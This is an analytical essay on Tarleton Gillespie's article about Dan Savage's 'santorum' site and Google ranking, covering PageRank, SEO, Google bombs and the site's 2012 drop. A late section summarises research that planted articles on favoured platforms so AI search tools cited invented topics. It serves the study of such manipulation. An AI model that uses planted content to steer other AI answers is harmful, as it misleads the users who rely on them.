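# Tarleton Gillespie's "Algorithmically Recognizable": the Santorum case and how search engines judge relevance

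## How a protest site came to top the results for "santorum"

*Algorithmically Recognizable* (2017) is an article by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie about a campaign to change the search results for a United States senator's name. It appeared in the journal *Information, Communication and Society* (volume 20, issue 1, pages 63–80). In 2003 the sex columnist Dan Savage gave Senator Rick Santorum's surname an obscene meaning and put up a website to spread it. The site was the top Google result for "santorum" for most of the next decade, until it dropped abruptly in February 2012.

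Gillespie examines how people shape what they publish so that a search engine will pick it up, and how the search engine then distinguishes real signs of relevance (its estimate of how well a page answers a query) from imitations. He calls content shaped this way "algorithmically recognizable". When the article came out, he worked for Microsoft, whose search engine Bing competes with Google. He disclosed this as a possible conflict of interest and said he had done the research before joining the company.

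### The campaign, 2003 to 2011

In April 2003 Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, gave a long interview to the Associated Press. The Supreme Court was then considering a case about a Texas law against gay sex. In remarks that Fox News (2015) later reprinted, Santorum argued that if the court found a right to consensual sex at home, it would also have to accept bigamy, polygamy, incest and adultery. He said marriage had never included homosexuality, and set it apart from "man on child, man on dog, or whatever the case may be." The reporter replied that this was "sort of freaking me out," according to the Associated Press transcript. Gay-rights groups and Democrats protested. Jordan (2003), in *Santorum Seeks to Clarify Remarks on Gays*, reported Santorum's defense that he had "no problem with homosexuality", only with homosexual acts.

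Savage, who was raising an adopted son with his partner, replied in the *New York Times* on April 25. *G.O.P. Hypocrisy* (Savage, 2003) attacked the senator for failing to see that same-sex couples with children are families. Savage later admitted that he had already moved on when a reader suggested naming a sex act after Santorum so that nobody would forget the episode. He liked the idea and asked for nominations.

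Readers sent in more than 3,000 suggestions. In his May 29 Savage Love column, *Do the Santorum*, Savage explained which ones he had rejected (those that were too broad, too rare, fictional, or already had a perfectly good name) and asked readers to choose among eight finalists by email. On June 12 he announced the winner, the mix of lubricant and fecal matter that anal sex sometimes leaves behind. The reader who nominated it had proposed a substance rather than an act, reasoning that nobody would want to "santorum" a person they liked.

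Soon after the vote, Savage bought two web addresses, santorum.com and spreadingsantorum.com, and posted the definition at both. The second, which became the better known, was for years little more than an opening page showing the definition. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to it, and by Gillespie's account it quickly rose to first place on Google for "santorum". A Savage column in CityBeat, written after linguists had voted the word the most outrageous of 2004, described the new meaning as "still the No. 1 result" for the surname.

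Santorum lost his seat in 2006 by 17 points. Mother Jones wrote in 2011 that people often credited the site with contributing to the defeat, but nobody has shown that it did, and a search result alone is unlikely to explain so large a margin. Gillespie thinks the effect is hard to know. Savage, writing in The Gay & Lesbian Review, claimed only a "small smidge of credit", which he shared with the readers who had proposed, written and voted for the definition.

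The site then changed little but stayed at or near the top of the results. In 2010 Savage offered to take it down if Santorum gave $5 million to Freedom to Marry, a group that campaigned for same-sex marriage. Santorum did not accept. By February 2011 he was preparing to run for president, and his advisers told the newspaper *Roll Call* that pushing the site down in Google's results was virtually impossible. They had considered asking supporters to write blog posts and steer traffic to Santorum's own pages, but decided it would cost too much.

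Santorum's presidential run revived the old joke. Savage added a blog that followed criticism of Santorum and every new mention of the definition, and buttons for sharing the site on Facebook and Google+. Reporters with months of primary coverage to fill wrote about the "Google problem", and the comedians Jon Stewart, Stephen Colbert and Bill Maher repeatedly mentioned it. Each mention led curious people to search Google, where some of them clicked on Savage's site. When Santorum complained about the result in September 2011 and asked Google to remove it, his name became the sixth-fastest-rising search on Google in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rick Santorum tries to solve his Google problem*.

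### How links lifted the site

Google's founders treated a link from one page to another much as scholars treat a citation. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), described the scoring method they built on this idea and named it PageRank. A page earns a high score if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. In its usual form the rule is:

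score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of score(q)/links(q)

N is the number of pages on the web. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links going out from q, so a page divides what it passes on equally among the pages it links to. The constant d, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explained the rule by imagining a "random surfer" who clicks from link to link, now and then gets bored, and starts again on a page picked at random. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 times in 100 and jumps the other 15. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there. (Their paper printed the first term as 1 − d, without the N. Their remark that all the scores add up to one requires the division.)

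A toy web of six pages shows what this meant for Savage. Three blogs link to Savage's site, one other page links to Santorum's official site, and there are no other links.

| Page | Incoming links | Score before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three blogs | none | 0.15/6 = 0.025 |
| The other linking page | none | 0.15/6 = 0.025 |
| Savage's site | three | 0.025 + 0.85 × 3 × 0.025 = 0.089 |
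| Official site | one | 0.025 + 0.85 × 0.025 = 0.046 |

Savage's site ranks higher, with three times as many links and a little less than twice the score. The gap in scores is smaller because every page starts from the same 0.025. The six scores add up to only 0.235, since the two linked sites have no outgoing links and pass no score on. The usual remedy is to treat such a page as if it linked to every page. Bressan, Peserico and Pretto (2016) note in *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* that this rescales the scores without changing their ratios or order. After rescaling, the two sites score about 0.378 and 0.197.

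Links also differ in weight. A page with a score of 0.25, ten times a blog's, and a single outgoing link passes on 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, as much as ten blogs combined. If such a page linked to the official site in the toy web, Savage would lose his lead. If it had ten outgoing links, each would be worth no more than a link from one blog. So a link from a prominent news site could matter more to Savage than links from many of his fans, and the coverage in 2011 brought him some links from such sites.

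A page's PageRank doesn't depend on the query, however. Anchor text, the clickable words of a link, helps connect the linked page to a particular word. Most search engines of the 1990s counted those words only toward the page containing the link. Brin and Page also counted them toward the page it pointed to, on the grounds that other people often describe a page more accurately than its own text does. Their prototype could even use anchor text to return pages it had never downloaded, such as the first result in their demonstration search for "bill clinton". So when a blogger made the word "Santorum" a link to spreadingsantorum.com, the link both raised the site's PageRank and connected the site to the surname.

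In their paper, Brin and Page illustrated how badly existing search engines worked with one that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". They thought someone searching for a president's name should get something better, and they proposed using links as part of the solution. Five years later, a very short page insulting a politician reached the top of Google's results, in large part because of links.

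Google never ranked pages by links alone. The 1998 prototype gave separate weights to words in a page's title, address, anchor text and body, and also considered type size. Extra repetitions of a word soon stopped counting, and the designers tried to keep any single factor from having too much influence. Google later said it used more than 200 signals, a figure it had been giving for several years when Search Engine Land published *Dear Bing, We Have 10,000 Ranking Signals To Your 1,000. Love, Google*. Google's current guide to its ranking systems still lists PageRank among the core ones, though PageRank has changed a lot. The toy web shows which way links pushed Savage's site, but not how far, because Google has never published the weights.

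Savage could control some of those other signals. Designing and promoting a site so that it ranks higher is called search engine optimization, or SEO, and a whole industry sells it. Early practitioners put invisible text at the bottom of pages or joined "web rings", whose members agreed to link to one another. Savage's splash page used another old technique, placing the words "santorum, senator, rick santorum" in its meta tags, which are labels in a page's code that visitors do not see. The tags probably did little on Google. Its prototype had recorded words in meta tags, but Brin and Page already complained that people used hidden text to mislead search engines. Google (2009) stated that it had ignored the keywords tag for years and used the description tag only for the snippet of text under a result. The web addresses may have helped more, since both contained the surname and Google took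 some account of words in addresses.

Many people, including the *Westword* columnist Calhoun, called the campaign a "Google bomb", but the term properly refers to a different trick. *A quick word about Googlebombs* (Moulton and Carattini, 2007), a post on Google's official blog, defines it as a prank in which people try to make someone else's site rank for an obscure or meaningless query. In the best-known example, pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became the top result for that phrase. The trick depended on anchor text, and it worked partly because no other page was more relevant to the phrase. It did not affect searches for Bush's own name, so only people who already knew the joke would find it.

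Savage targeted the name itself, with a page that was about Santorum. Fortune's *Santorum's Google problem isn't Google's problem* (2012) distinguished this from a Google bomb, and Gillespie also holds that it wasn't one, whether or not it counts as gaming the system. In January 2007 Google introduced an automatic fix that blunted many Google bombs, but Savage's site held its place for another five years.

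### How many links, and for which search

The only published figures on the size of Savage's advantage date from 2010. That September, the linguistics blog Language Log quoted a search-marketing expert whom *Mother Jones* had interviewed, in a post titled *Ann Althouse for president?* The expert said that more than 13,000 links led to Savage's site, against 5,000 to the site of Santorum's own organization, America's Foundation, and called this "a very big deficit".

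Both numbers were small by the standards of the web. The post found about 63,000 links to Sarah Palin's political site and 486,000 to Language Log itself. Savage only had to outrank the few pages relevant to one uncommon surname, and his readers were numerous and keen enough to do it. The counts are rough evidence, because they don't show how strong the linking pages were or what words the links used. A site with many pages also attracts links more easily than a site with few, which makes the total for Savage's small site somewhat more impressive.

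Search Engine Land's *Why Does Microsoft's Bing Search Engine Hate Rick Santorum?* compared Google and Bing results the day after Santorum won three states in early February 2012. For the surname alone, Savage's site was the first regular result on both, and the official site was fourth on Google and third on Bing. For "Rick Santorum", the official site came first on both. Much of the coverage was careless about this difference. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that Savage's site came up first when someone searched for "Santorum's name", and Gillespie writes of "all searches for the public figure's name", but neither description is right for early 2012.

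Anchor text may explain part of the difference, if Savage's supporters tended to use only the surname in their links while people linking to the campaign used the full name, but nobody seems to have checked. The surname was also the more ambiguous query. By 2012, someone who typed "santorum" might have wanted the candidate, the definition, or the story of how the two became connected.

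## Gillespie's argument that everyone shapes content for the algorithm

Gillespie says Savage and his readers deliberately pushed aside the other results for "santorum". He thinks research on algorithms tends to overlook people who act this way, which he attributes to three mistakes. Scholars treat an algorithm as a single object, separate from the people and institutions that run it. They treat it as a guarded secret that outsiders therefore cannot criticize. They also treat the world it works on as simple and untouched until the algorithm distorts it.

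Gillespie's article is mainly about the last of these. Publishers want search engines to select their pages, and they work out what will get them selected, though scholars often write as if the pages simply wait to be chosen. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who sees search engines as advisers, had already complained that debates about them left out the user. Gillespie adds that they also leave out the publisher.

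If publishers adapt to a ranking system, researchers can also get around its secrecy and learn something about it by watching what publishers do. This method needs care because people often act on outdated or mistaken theories of how the system works. For example, the meta tags on Savage's splash page are weak evidence of how Google worked in 2003.

### What "algorithmically recognizable" means

The phrase "algorithmically recognizable" goes back to Gillespie's 2014 chapter *The Relevance of Algorithms*, which applied it to the ways people adjust ordinary habits to suit a tool that could spread their work. Someone who adds a hashtag to a tweet is talking to other people but also shaping the message so that Twitter's search will find and distribute it. Teenagers tagged their Facebook updates with unrelated brand names, hoping the site would show the updates to more of their friends. Gillespie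 sees professional SEO as only the "leading edge" of something nearly everyone does. The chapter also covered people who wanted to hide from software. Users of file-sharing services such as Napster misspelled musicians' names, as in "Britny Speers", so that fans could find a recording but the record industry's programs could not.

The 2017 article uses "algorithmically recognizable" more narrowly. Google's engineers count links and clicks because they take them as signs that people found a page useful and weren't trying to affect its ranking. But once publishers know that links and clicks count, they have a reason to produce them on purpose. Being algorithmically recognizable means simulating that unplanned activity, in competition with others doing the same. A search company then has to both estimate relevance and separate genuine signals from gaming, meaning signals that people produce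 in ways the company regards as illegitimate. Gillespie calls this distinction "arbitrary but conventional".

### Where Savage's readers fall

To show how hard the distinction is to draw, Gillespie lists ways of getting links, from the most suspect to the most innocent. The Santorum case includes examples of most of them.

| Way of getting links | In the Santorum case |
|---|---|
| Link spam | None known |
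| Paying for links | None known |
| Encouraging readers to link | Savage's organized readers; later, the Santorum campaign's requests to bloggers |
| Links from people already invested in the project | Readers who had proposed definitions or voted on them |
| Sharing a page in the hope that it will spread | The Facebook and Google+ buttons on Savage's site |
| Links from strangers who come across the page | Some bloggers and reporters |

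Gillespie doubts that anyone can separate these cleanly, in ethics or in practice. He suspects that links from strangers, usually held up as the ideal, are becoming rare.

Savage's readers belong in the middle of the table. Gillespie calls their effort coordinated, though he quotes no appeal from Savage for links. Nobody has sorted by motive the roughly 13,000 links that led to the site by 2010. One link could also fit several rows, since a reader who had voted for the definition, saw it again in the column and then linked to it from a blog was invested, encouraged and sharing at once.

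Everyone may shape content for the algorithm, but very few people have the reach to do it as effectively as Savage did. Google adds up links from millions of people who mostly act separately, so an organized group has to match the volume of everyone else's ordinary linking. Savage had a syndicated column, a podcast and a devoted readership, which overlapped with a community of gay activists who already knew how to attract political attention. A blogger with few readers could have told the same joke and used the same techniques without affecting the search results.

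Calling the campaign a Google bomb, or refusing to, doesn't settle whether it was legitimate. Dan Mitchell rejected the label in Fortune and wrote that Savage and his supporters had used "no algorithm-thwarting trickery". He thought the site topped the results for "santorum" for the same reasons that Starbucks tops them for "coffee". That comparison supports Gillespie's argument at least as much as Mitchell's, since companies also urge their customers to post about them, sometimes for a reward.

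Gillespie rejects the label because Savage's site, unlike the prank on Bush, reached people who weren't in on the joke. His reason makes the campaign more aggressive than a Google bomb, whereas Mitchell's clears the site of wrongdoing. The closest parallel he finds in tactics, though not in politics, is martinlutherking.org. The white supremacist group Stormfront secured that address in 1999 and posted a slanderous profile of King that looked at first like an encyclopedia entry. For years it was Google's top result for "Martin Luther King Jr". The comparison is a little unfair to Savage, because Stormfront's page relied on readers mistaking it for something respectable, and nobody could have mistaken Savage's splash page for the senator's own site.

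Others do use the term. NPR's *How Do You Solve A Google Problem Like Rick Santorum's?*, a report from the 2016 primary season, described Savage as enlisting "a digital army" to Google bomb the senator. The term fits if it covers any organized linking campaign, but not under Google's narrower definition. Gillespie wavers on the harder question of whether organized linking is a fair way to rise in search results. He calls the distinction between gaming and genuine linking "a false one", but a page later writes that the early tactics of Savage and his readers "arguably were" designed to game search engines.

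### Spam, news and elections

Gillespie takes part of his case from Finn Brunton's *Spam* (2013), a history of unwanted messages on the internet. As Gillespie reports it, Brunton starts from the idea that all communication is tactical. Spam has no fixed content or style, and the word covers whatever the filters and rules of the day shut out as illegitimate. Gillespie concludes that Google is a spam filter too. Spammers plant links in blog comments, build "link farms" (sites that exist to link to other sites) and fake visits from users. These tactics copy the way people sincerely draw attention to a page by showing that others support it. Political organizers do the same, and a filter that catches spammers may catch them as well.

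Taken literally, Brunton's definition implies that a filter can never make a mistake, because spam is whatever the filter removes. Yet Gillespie worries that filters will wrongly block activism, and judging a block to be wrong requires some standard other than the filter's own verdict. Brunton seems to accept this when he writes that the friction comes at the "blurry places" and not over the most egregious cases. His definition is more useful for describing how the range of things called spam changes than for explaining what makes spam bad.

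Reporters and comedians also kept Savage's site in the news during the primaries, many without meaning to help him. Gillespie compares such surges of attention to tides, driven by election calendars, media events and the daily routines of journalism instead of the moon. Google had to decide whether a burst of links from prominent news sites showed that the page had become more relevant or only reflected coverage of the primaries.

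A textbook formula from statistics helps explain why this matters. Suppose each of n links is a noisy sign of a page's value, and any two of them have a correlation of r because the same event prompted them. Together they carry as much information as this number of independent links:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 1,000 links are uncorrelated, they are equivalent to 1,000 independent opinions. With a correlation of only 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, they are equivalent to about 10. In the second case, a search engine that counted every link as a separate opinion would badly overestimate how much evidence the links provide.

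Gillespie is right that links are rarely independent, but that doesn't mean a news cycle and a linking campaign call for the same treatment. They are "coordinated" in different senses. Savage's readers shared a purpose, whereas the reporters were all responding to the election, and probably few of them cared where his site ranked. A surge in news coverage can also reflect a real change in what people want to find, since many who typed "santorum" in 2011 had just heard about the site and were looking for it.

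### Newspapers and broadcasters

Gillespie's main conclusion is that none of this is unique to search engines. Newspapers, broadcasters, publishers and libraries also choose what to pass on, and people have always shaped their material to get it selected. He quotes the sociologist Michael Schudson, who wrote in 1989 that those who supply information to the press "anticipate the criteria of the gatekeepers". Press officers, for example, time a release to make the evening broadcast or give a cable channel ready-made video. Google is powerful because it stands between publishers and the public, where it can make things visible and certify what they mean; its use of algorithms to do this is secondary.

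Gillespie applies the same reasoning to Santorum. The candidate's campaign website also tried to attach a meaning to his name, by introducing him as a conservative committed to restoring the American Dream. His Republican rivals tried to attach others, such as "too conservative". Gillespie suggests that Santorum's "man on dog" remark was itself a kind of "broadcast spam", designed so that newspapers and television would repeat it.

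The press release is a good parallel, since its author writes it for editors. The sound bite is a weaker parallel. Gillespie calls the remark "deliberately constructed" but gives no evidence that Santorum planned it, and many remarks spread widely without anyone having designed them to. Santorum's later attempt to clarify the remark suggests, if anything, that he did not plan it.

The conclusion also plays down a contrast Gillespie himself drew in the 2014 chapter, between an editorial logic, in which trained experts make choices, and an algorithmic logic, in which a machine follows procedures that people designed. Editors and Google's engineers face the same problem, but an editor can look at one press release, call the sender and throw the release away. The engineers mostly write rules that apply to millions of pages they'll never see, so any rule against Savage's methods would also affect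 people who had nothing to do with him.

### Whether a blurred line is still a line

The Santorum campaign's search work, which Gillespie's article doesn't describe, supports his claim that everyone shapes content for the algorithm. Eric Sherred, the campaign's digital strategist, told NPR that fixing the "Google problem" was pretty much his team's top priority. They posted something containing Rick Santorum's name every day and asked friendly bloggers for links. In early 2011 Santorum's advisers had dismissed a similar plan as too expensive. Sherred's requests to bloggers belong in the same row of the table as Savage's organizing of his readers, if the two are judged by method alone.

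Sherred recalled that the campaign's site finally reached number one a few weeks before the Iowa caucuses of January 2012. That seems to conflict with a Fortune report that Savage's site still ranked first for "santorum" that February. Sherred probably meant searches for the full name, for which the official site did rank first by then.

Stephen Colbert's contribution is harder to defend as ordinary publicity. In February 2011, he told viewers to google Santorum and click the links to the definition "over and over again". Google's head of communications later named clicking, along with linking, as a way for users to indicate the best answer. A viewer who clicks ten times sends ten signals of a single opinion. Nobody has shown that the appeal affected the ranking, and Savage's site was already at the top. But if the joke had worked as described, it would have inflated the count, unlike a blogger's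 single link.

The obvious objection to Gillespie is that a distinction can be blurred in the middle and still be clear at the ends, like the one between day and night. Most links fall between spam and spontaneous approval, but that doesn't make the distinction false. In 2011 the *New York Times* exposed the retailer J.C. Penney for having large numbers of irrelevant pages link to its site, and Google lowered the site's ranking. It would be odd to say that those links differed from a satisfied customer's only by convention.

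Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among SEO consultants in Britain, published in 2019, strengthens the objection. In *Rethinking Gaming*, a summary of the study, Kozlowska (2021) explains that Google publishes guidelines on good and bad optimization and that the consultants work in the gray area between them. They have to do enough to raise a client's site but not so much that Google penalizes it. Ziewitz calls the effort of working out what is acceptable "ethical work", which the consultants would have little reason to do if there were no line between acceptable and unacceptable optimization.

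The best reply, also found in the same study, is that the boundary moves, Google has most of the say over where it goes, and Google leaves the consultants to work out what it means for a particular client. Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable when paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business should get more leeway than a big retailer. Examining the link itself can't settle these questions. The boundary is then "arbitrary but conventional" much as a voting age is. Children and adults differ in maturity, but lawmakers still have to choose between 16 and 18, and they could reasonably choose either.

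On that reading Gillespie has a good argument, though he should give up the word "false". One could try to replace the convention with a principle, such as counting a link if the person who made it sincerely wants others to see the page. J.C. Penney's links fail that test. A stranger's recommendation passes, and so do the links from Savage's readers, because they meant what they were saying about Santorum. But if a link counts only when its author wasn't trying to change the ranking, many of the readers' links probably fail, and so do those from bloggers who linked to Santorum's site as a favor to his campaign. The readers were both sincere and strategic, and a search company has to decide which matters more.

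### AI answers

Chatbots can hide the publisher altogether. For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024), Gillespie ran five writing prompts 50 times each in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing in the spring of 2023. One prompt asked for a story about two people who fall in love and didn't mention their gender. One of the 198 resulting stories was clearly about a queer couple, although the tools would write such a story on request. The models are long out of date, but his worry doesn't depend on the exact count. A few design teams set the defaults, and each user sees only one private answer, whereas reporters could check the top result for "santorum" and comedians could joke about it.

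AI search tools retrieve web pages, write an answer and cite some of the pages, so publishers again have a reason to shape their content for an algorithm. An industry called generative engine optimization already sells help with getting cited. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

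The most careful test so far is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China. The researchers first recorded which websites ten AI search tools tended to cite, then posted articles on nine publishing platforms that the tools favored. The articles covered three topics: an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and the familiar debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each followed a template with short paragraphs, subheadings, questions and answers, and at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or attributed quotations. The articles were a very literal example of algorithmically recognizable content. The researchers queried the tools every day for a week.

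| Planted topic | Tools that cited it, of all 10 | Tools that cited it, of the 4 for the English-language web | Share of answers citing it, from a tool's first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 4 | 63% |
| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 | 1 | 19% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 0 | 36% |

The four English-web tools were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. The invented concept had no competition, while the debate about programmers already had plenty of coverage. Santorum's uncommon surname gave Savage a similar advantage. Liu and colleagues warn that the topics differed in other ways too, so competition may not fully explain the result. When they planted ten more invented topics, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, at least one tool picked up nine of them. They avoided political subjects on ethical grounds, so the study doesn't show how a planted claim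 about a senator would do.

The choice of platform mattered a great deal. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a platform that the tools often cited appeared in their answers before its counterpart on a platform they rarely or never cited. One counterpart appeared only after 20 posts. Another was on a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves, and the tools cited none of the 40 posts there within a week. That site was the closest thing in the study to Savage's own page, but it lacked his thousands of links. For $14, a commercial vendor put 13 posts about an invented research method on five Chinese platforms in under half an hour. An hour later, the Chinese tool Doubao was citing one of the posts.

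## Why the site fell in Google's results in February 2012

Savage's site stayed first in Google's results for "santorum" through the early primaries. Fortune still found it there on February 10, three days after Santorum won Colorado, Minnesota and Missouri. On February 29, the day after Santorum lost the Michigan primary, Patrick Caldwell of *The American Prospect* searched for the surname and found that the splash page with the definition was no longer on the first page of results.

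The top regular result was now an entry in Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang. The entry repeated Savage's definition word for word. Santorum's campaign site came further down, below a box of news stories, and Savage's blog was near the bottom of the page. Gillespie calls this a "largely pyrrhic" victory for Santorum.

### What moved

Urban Dictionary's entry soon lost the top spot, and on March 1 the trade site Search Engine Watch reported that it had slipped to fourth overnight. Reports disagree on where the splash page went. Search Engine Watch found it on the second page, while GeekWire put "Spreading Santorum" sixth, just behind the official site. ABC News' *Santorum's Google Problem*, also from March 1, reported that some users saw it low on the first page and others on the second.

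Two people searching Google at the same moment could see different lists, because Google personalizes results and tests changes by giving thousands of users a trial version of the ranking without telling them. Some reporters may also have mixed up Savage's pages. The splash page and the blog had the same title and description, and another version of the splash page, at an address ending in "index2.html", had begun to appear in the results.

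ABC News' *Rick Santorum's 'Google Problem' Solves Itself*, a February article with no exact date, reported that the site had already left the top five. It almost certainly dates from February 29, the day that Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history* gives for the drop. The ABC article opens with a remark about Santorum's trouble pulling off upset wins, which suits the day after the Michigan primary much better than the weeks after he had won three states in one night. It also says Google had not yet commented, and Google had done so by March 1. The date matters because if the site fell in the middle of the month, the changes Google made at the end of February can't be the cause.

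### Six explanations

On February 27 Google published a list of 40 recent changes to its search engine, a record for its monthly series. The list, *Search quality highlights* (2012), covered the whole month, though Gillespie describes the changes as a single upgrade. Most were already in place, and "a handful", which Google didn't identify, were due that day and the next. Many of the changes, such as better spelling correction in Korean and weather reports for Turkish users, could not have affected Savage's site.

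The timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. Google told reporters that it made more than 500 changes in a typical year, or about ten a week, so almost any drop would come soon after one of them.

On March 1, the splash page was still the first result on Bing. It was also first on Yahoo, but Yahoo took its results from Bing, so its ranking isn't separate evidence. If the public had lost interest in the site, or people had removed their links to it, Bing's results would probably have changed too, so something specific to Google must have played a part. Bing's ranking also counts against ABC News's early suggestion that Santorum's long run near the top of the polls had pushed the site down.

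The other comparison is with a page about Mitt Romney that a web designer named Jack Shepler launched in January 2012. It defined "romney" as "to defecate in terror." Parnass (2012), in *The Google Problem*, found it among the top results for "Romney", and it apparently kept its ranking when Savage's page fell. Search Engine Watch took this as proof that Google had not done Santorum a favor, but it proves little about that, since Santorum had complained to Google and nobody has reported a similar complaint from Romney. The comparison is more useful for testing rules that would affect any page consisting of one rude definition.

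| Explanation | Splash page fell, blog stayed | Urban Dictionary rose to first | Anti-Romney page stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch change | Fits: the blog was mostly political news | Poor fit: its entry was at least as explicit | Fits: the joke was crude but not sexual |
| Better detection of official pages | Fits if Google had mistaken the splash page for an official one | Fits: it may simply have moved up | Fits if Google never made that mistake about it |
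| Panda filter against low-quality sites | Fits: the splash page had almost no text | Fits: it may simply have moved up | Poor fit: it was also a bare definition |
| Change in link evaluation | Possible | Possible | Unclear: it relied on links too |
| The site's technical faults | Fits: the two pages competed | Fits: it may simply have moved up | Fits: it was a separate site |
| Manual intervention | Fits | Poor fit: the definition was still on top | No help either way |

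SafeSearch is Google's system for detecting and filtering sexually explicit results. According to the February list, a change to SafeSearch meant that "irrelevant adult content is less likely to show up for many queries." Danny Sullivan, the editor of Search Engine Land, was still weighing several explanations when a Google representative told him that this change had caused the site's fall. Google never said so publicly, according to Gillespie.

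Holmes, in *Santorum now a bit cleaner on Google*, objected that the explanation works only if SafeSearch affects people who have switched it off. Google answered, according to Gizmodo's *According to Google, Santorum Is No Longer Most Known for Being a ...*, that it now demoted irrelevant explicit pages whatever the user's SafeSearch setting. Google had said in 2011 that SafeSearch hid Savage's site from users who chose the restricted setting. So its software had probably labeled the page as adult long before the change, and Google only had to apply that label to ordinary searches.

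The Urban Dictionary entry is the main problem with the filter explanation. Gillespie finds it odd that the filter would miss a page with the same words, on a site full of sexual slang. The entry did slip to fourth, which may mean that the filter reached it late, or may have been ordinary daily variation.

Rishi Lakhani, a search consultant interviewed by Search Engine Watch, thought Google was hiding the real cause. In its February list, Google also said that many pages "previously misidentified as official" would lose that status. Lakhani suspected that Google had long mistaken the splash page for Santorum's official page, and that it blamed SafeSearch to avoid giving the public a clear example of the new official-page rule. His theory would explain how a page with hardly any new content stayed first for so long. Gillespie replies that the site was already at the top before Google's ranking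 took official status into account. Lakhani could still be right, because links could have lifted the page to the top in 2003 and a mistaken label could have helped keep it there later. But he had taken only a "cursory" look and offered no evidence of Google's motive.

Google introduced Panda in February 2011 to lower the ranking of "shallow and low-quality" sites. Google said the first version affected nearly 12 percent of results, and it updated the system about once a month afterwards. Gillespie doubts that Panda caused the fall, because the splash page dropped in the results but did not disappear. But Panda was designed to lower rankings, so a drop of this kind is consistent with it. A better reason for doubt is that the splash page, which contained only one sentence, had already stayed first through a year of Panda updates.

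The change in how Google evaluated links deserves more attention than it has had. Google said it was turning off a method, used for several years, that examined characteristics of links to help determine what the linked page was about. This sounds similar to the use of anchor text, which had connected Savage's site to the surname. Search Engine Watch considered this explanation but dropped it, reasoning that such a change would have affected far more than one page. It may well have affected others, but nobody seems to have checked.

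The remaining explanation is manual intervention, in which a company changes one particular result by hand. Google denied it: "We have not manually taken action to change the ranking of the site." The denial is the only direct evidence, but the results support it. Sullivan thought it significant that the splash page was still in Google's index. Anyone at Google who wanted to please Santorum would probably not have left a cruder version of the joke in first place. Gillespie allows that the update could have given Google political cover, but thinks this unlikely.

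### The site's own faults

Lakhani mainly blamed "poor SEO". The splash page had no unique content. Google had indexed several versions of the site's pages, with and without "www", and the splash page and the blog shared a title and description. The blog had fresher text and good links of its own, and the splash page was also passing all the value of its incoming links to the blog.

The PageRank formula shows why that last fault could matter. A page with a single outgoing link passes 85 percent of its score to the page it links to. The splash page would have kept its own score while giving the blog one nearly as high. If the blog didn't link back, it needed other links worth only about 15 percent of the splash page's score to draw level. Google's ranking was much more complicated by 2012, but the two pages still had the same title and perhaps similar scores, and the blog had far more text.

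Faults like these can't explain why the site fell when it did. Lakhani said the site's owners had last made changes the previous July, and he was surprised only that the drop "hasn't happened earlier". The page also still ranked first on Bing despite the same faults. Ryan Jones, the other consultant Search Engine Watch asked, guessed that technical problems and Google's recent changes had together caused the drop. He had briefly wondered whether Google was favoring fresher pages because of the primaries, but he ruled that out because an old Urban Dictionary entry ranked first.

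The site most likely fell for a combination of reasons. The SafeSearch change was probably the trigger, since Google cited it and the page was already labeled as adult. The duplicate pages may also have made the splash page easier to displace.

Gillespie quotes Lakhani's remark about poor SEO, then turns to official pages without mentioning the list of faults. He therefore passes over an explanation that fits his theory well. By adding the blog, Savage may have made it harder for Google to tell which page to show. If so, the site would have fallen because it failed to stay algorithmically recognizable. This explanation would also be less political than Gillespie's others, because choosing between two pages by the same publisher requires no view about sex, authority or activism.

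### Rules that nobody aimed at Savage

Gillespie thinks the implications are "far more significant" if Google did not demote the site on purpose. A deliberate demotion would be one decision about one page, whereas a general rule applies to every page. Such a rule can remove a piece of political speech without anyone intending to, and publishers then adapt to the rule.

Gillespie is right about the reach of such rules, but the accidental demotion is more significant only in the sense that the same rule affects many more people. A deliberate demotion would have been a worse abuse of power, because Google would have hidden a candidate's critic at the candidate's request during a primary.

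Gillespie discusses three distinctions that the February changes required Google to make, including the one between adult and other content. His examples are a child searching for "barbie doll" and a cancer patient searching for "breast exam". Showing either of them pornography is much worse than making someone who wants sex toys type a more specific query than "toys". If an unwanted explicit result does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, a search engine should show an explicit page only when more than 90 percent of searchers want it.

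Google had acknowledged that some people typing "santorum" wanted the definition, whereas hardly anyone who types "toys" wants sex toys. So it's doubtful that the page was "irrelevant adult content", though a cautious rule like the one above could demote it anyway. Demotion also hurt Savage more than it would hurt a shop selling sex toys, because people who want the shop can add a word to their search, while his joke depended on reaching people who had not asked for it. Gillespie points out that obscene mockery has a long history in Western politics, but admits that many critics thought this example did public debate more harm than good.

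The distinction between official and unofficial pages also has a practical defense. Millions of people rely on search engines to find accurate news and trustworthy businesses, and a convincing imitation of a bank's site can cost them money. Gillespie objects that favoring official pages amplifies people who already have money, credibility and other outlets. He says a search engine could instead favor unofficial pages because they lack those advantages. He raises this option to show that either choice relies on a theory of what good public debate looks like, not to recommend it.

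That point is sound, but it doesn't fit February 2012 well. The change Google described corrected mistakes about which pages were official. If Lakhani was right, Savage lost an advantage he had gained by mistake, and even someone who wanted search engines to favor outsiders would have no reason to defend that mistake. The official site also didn't take first place after the change.

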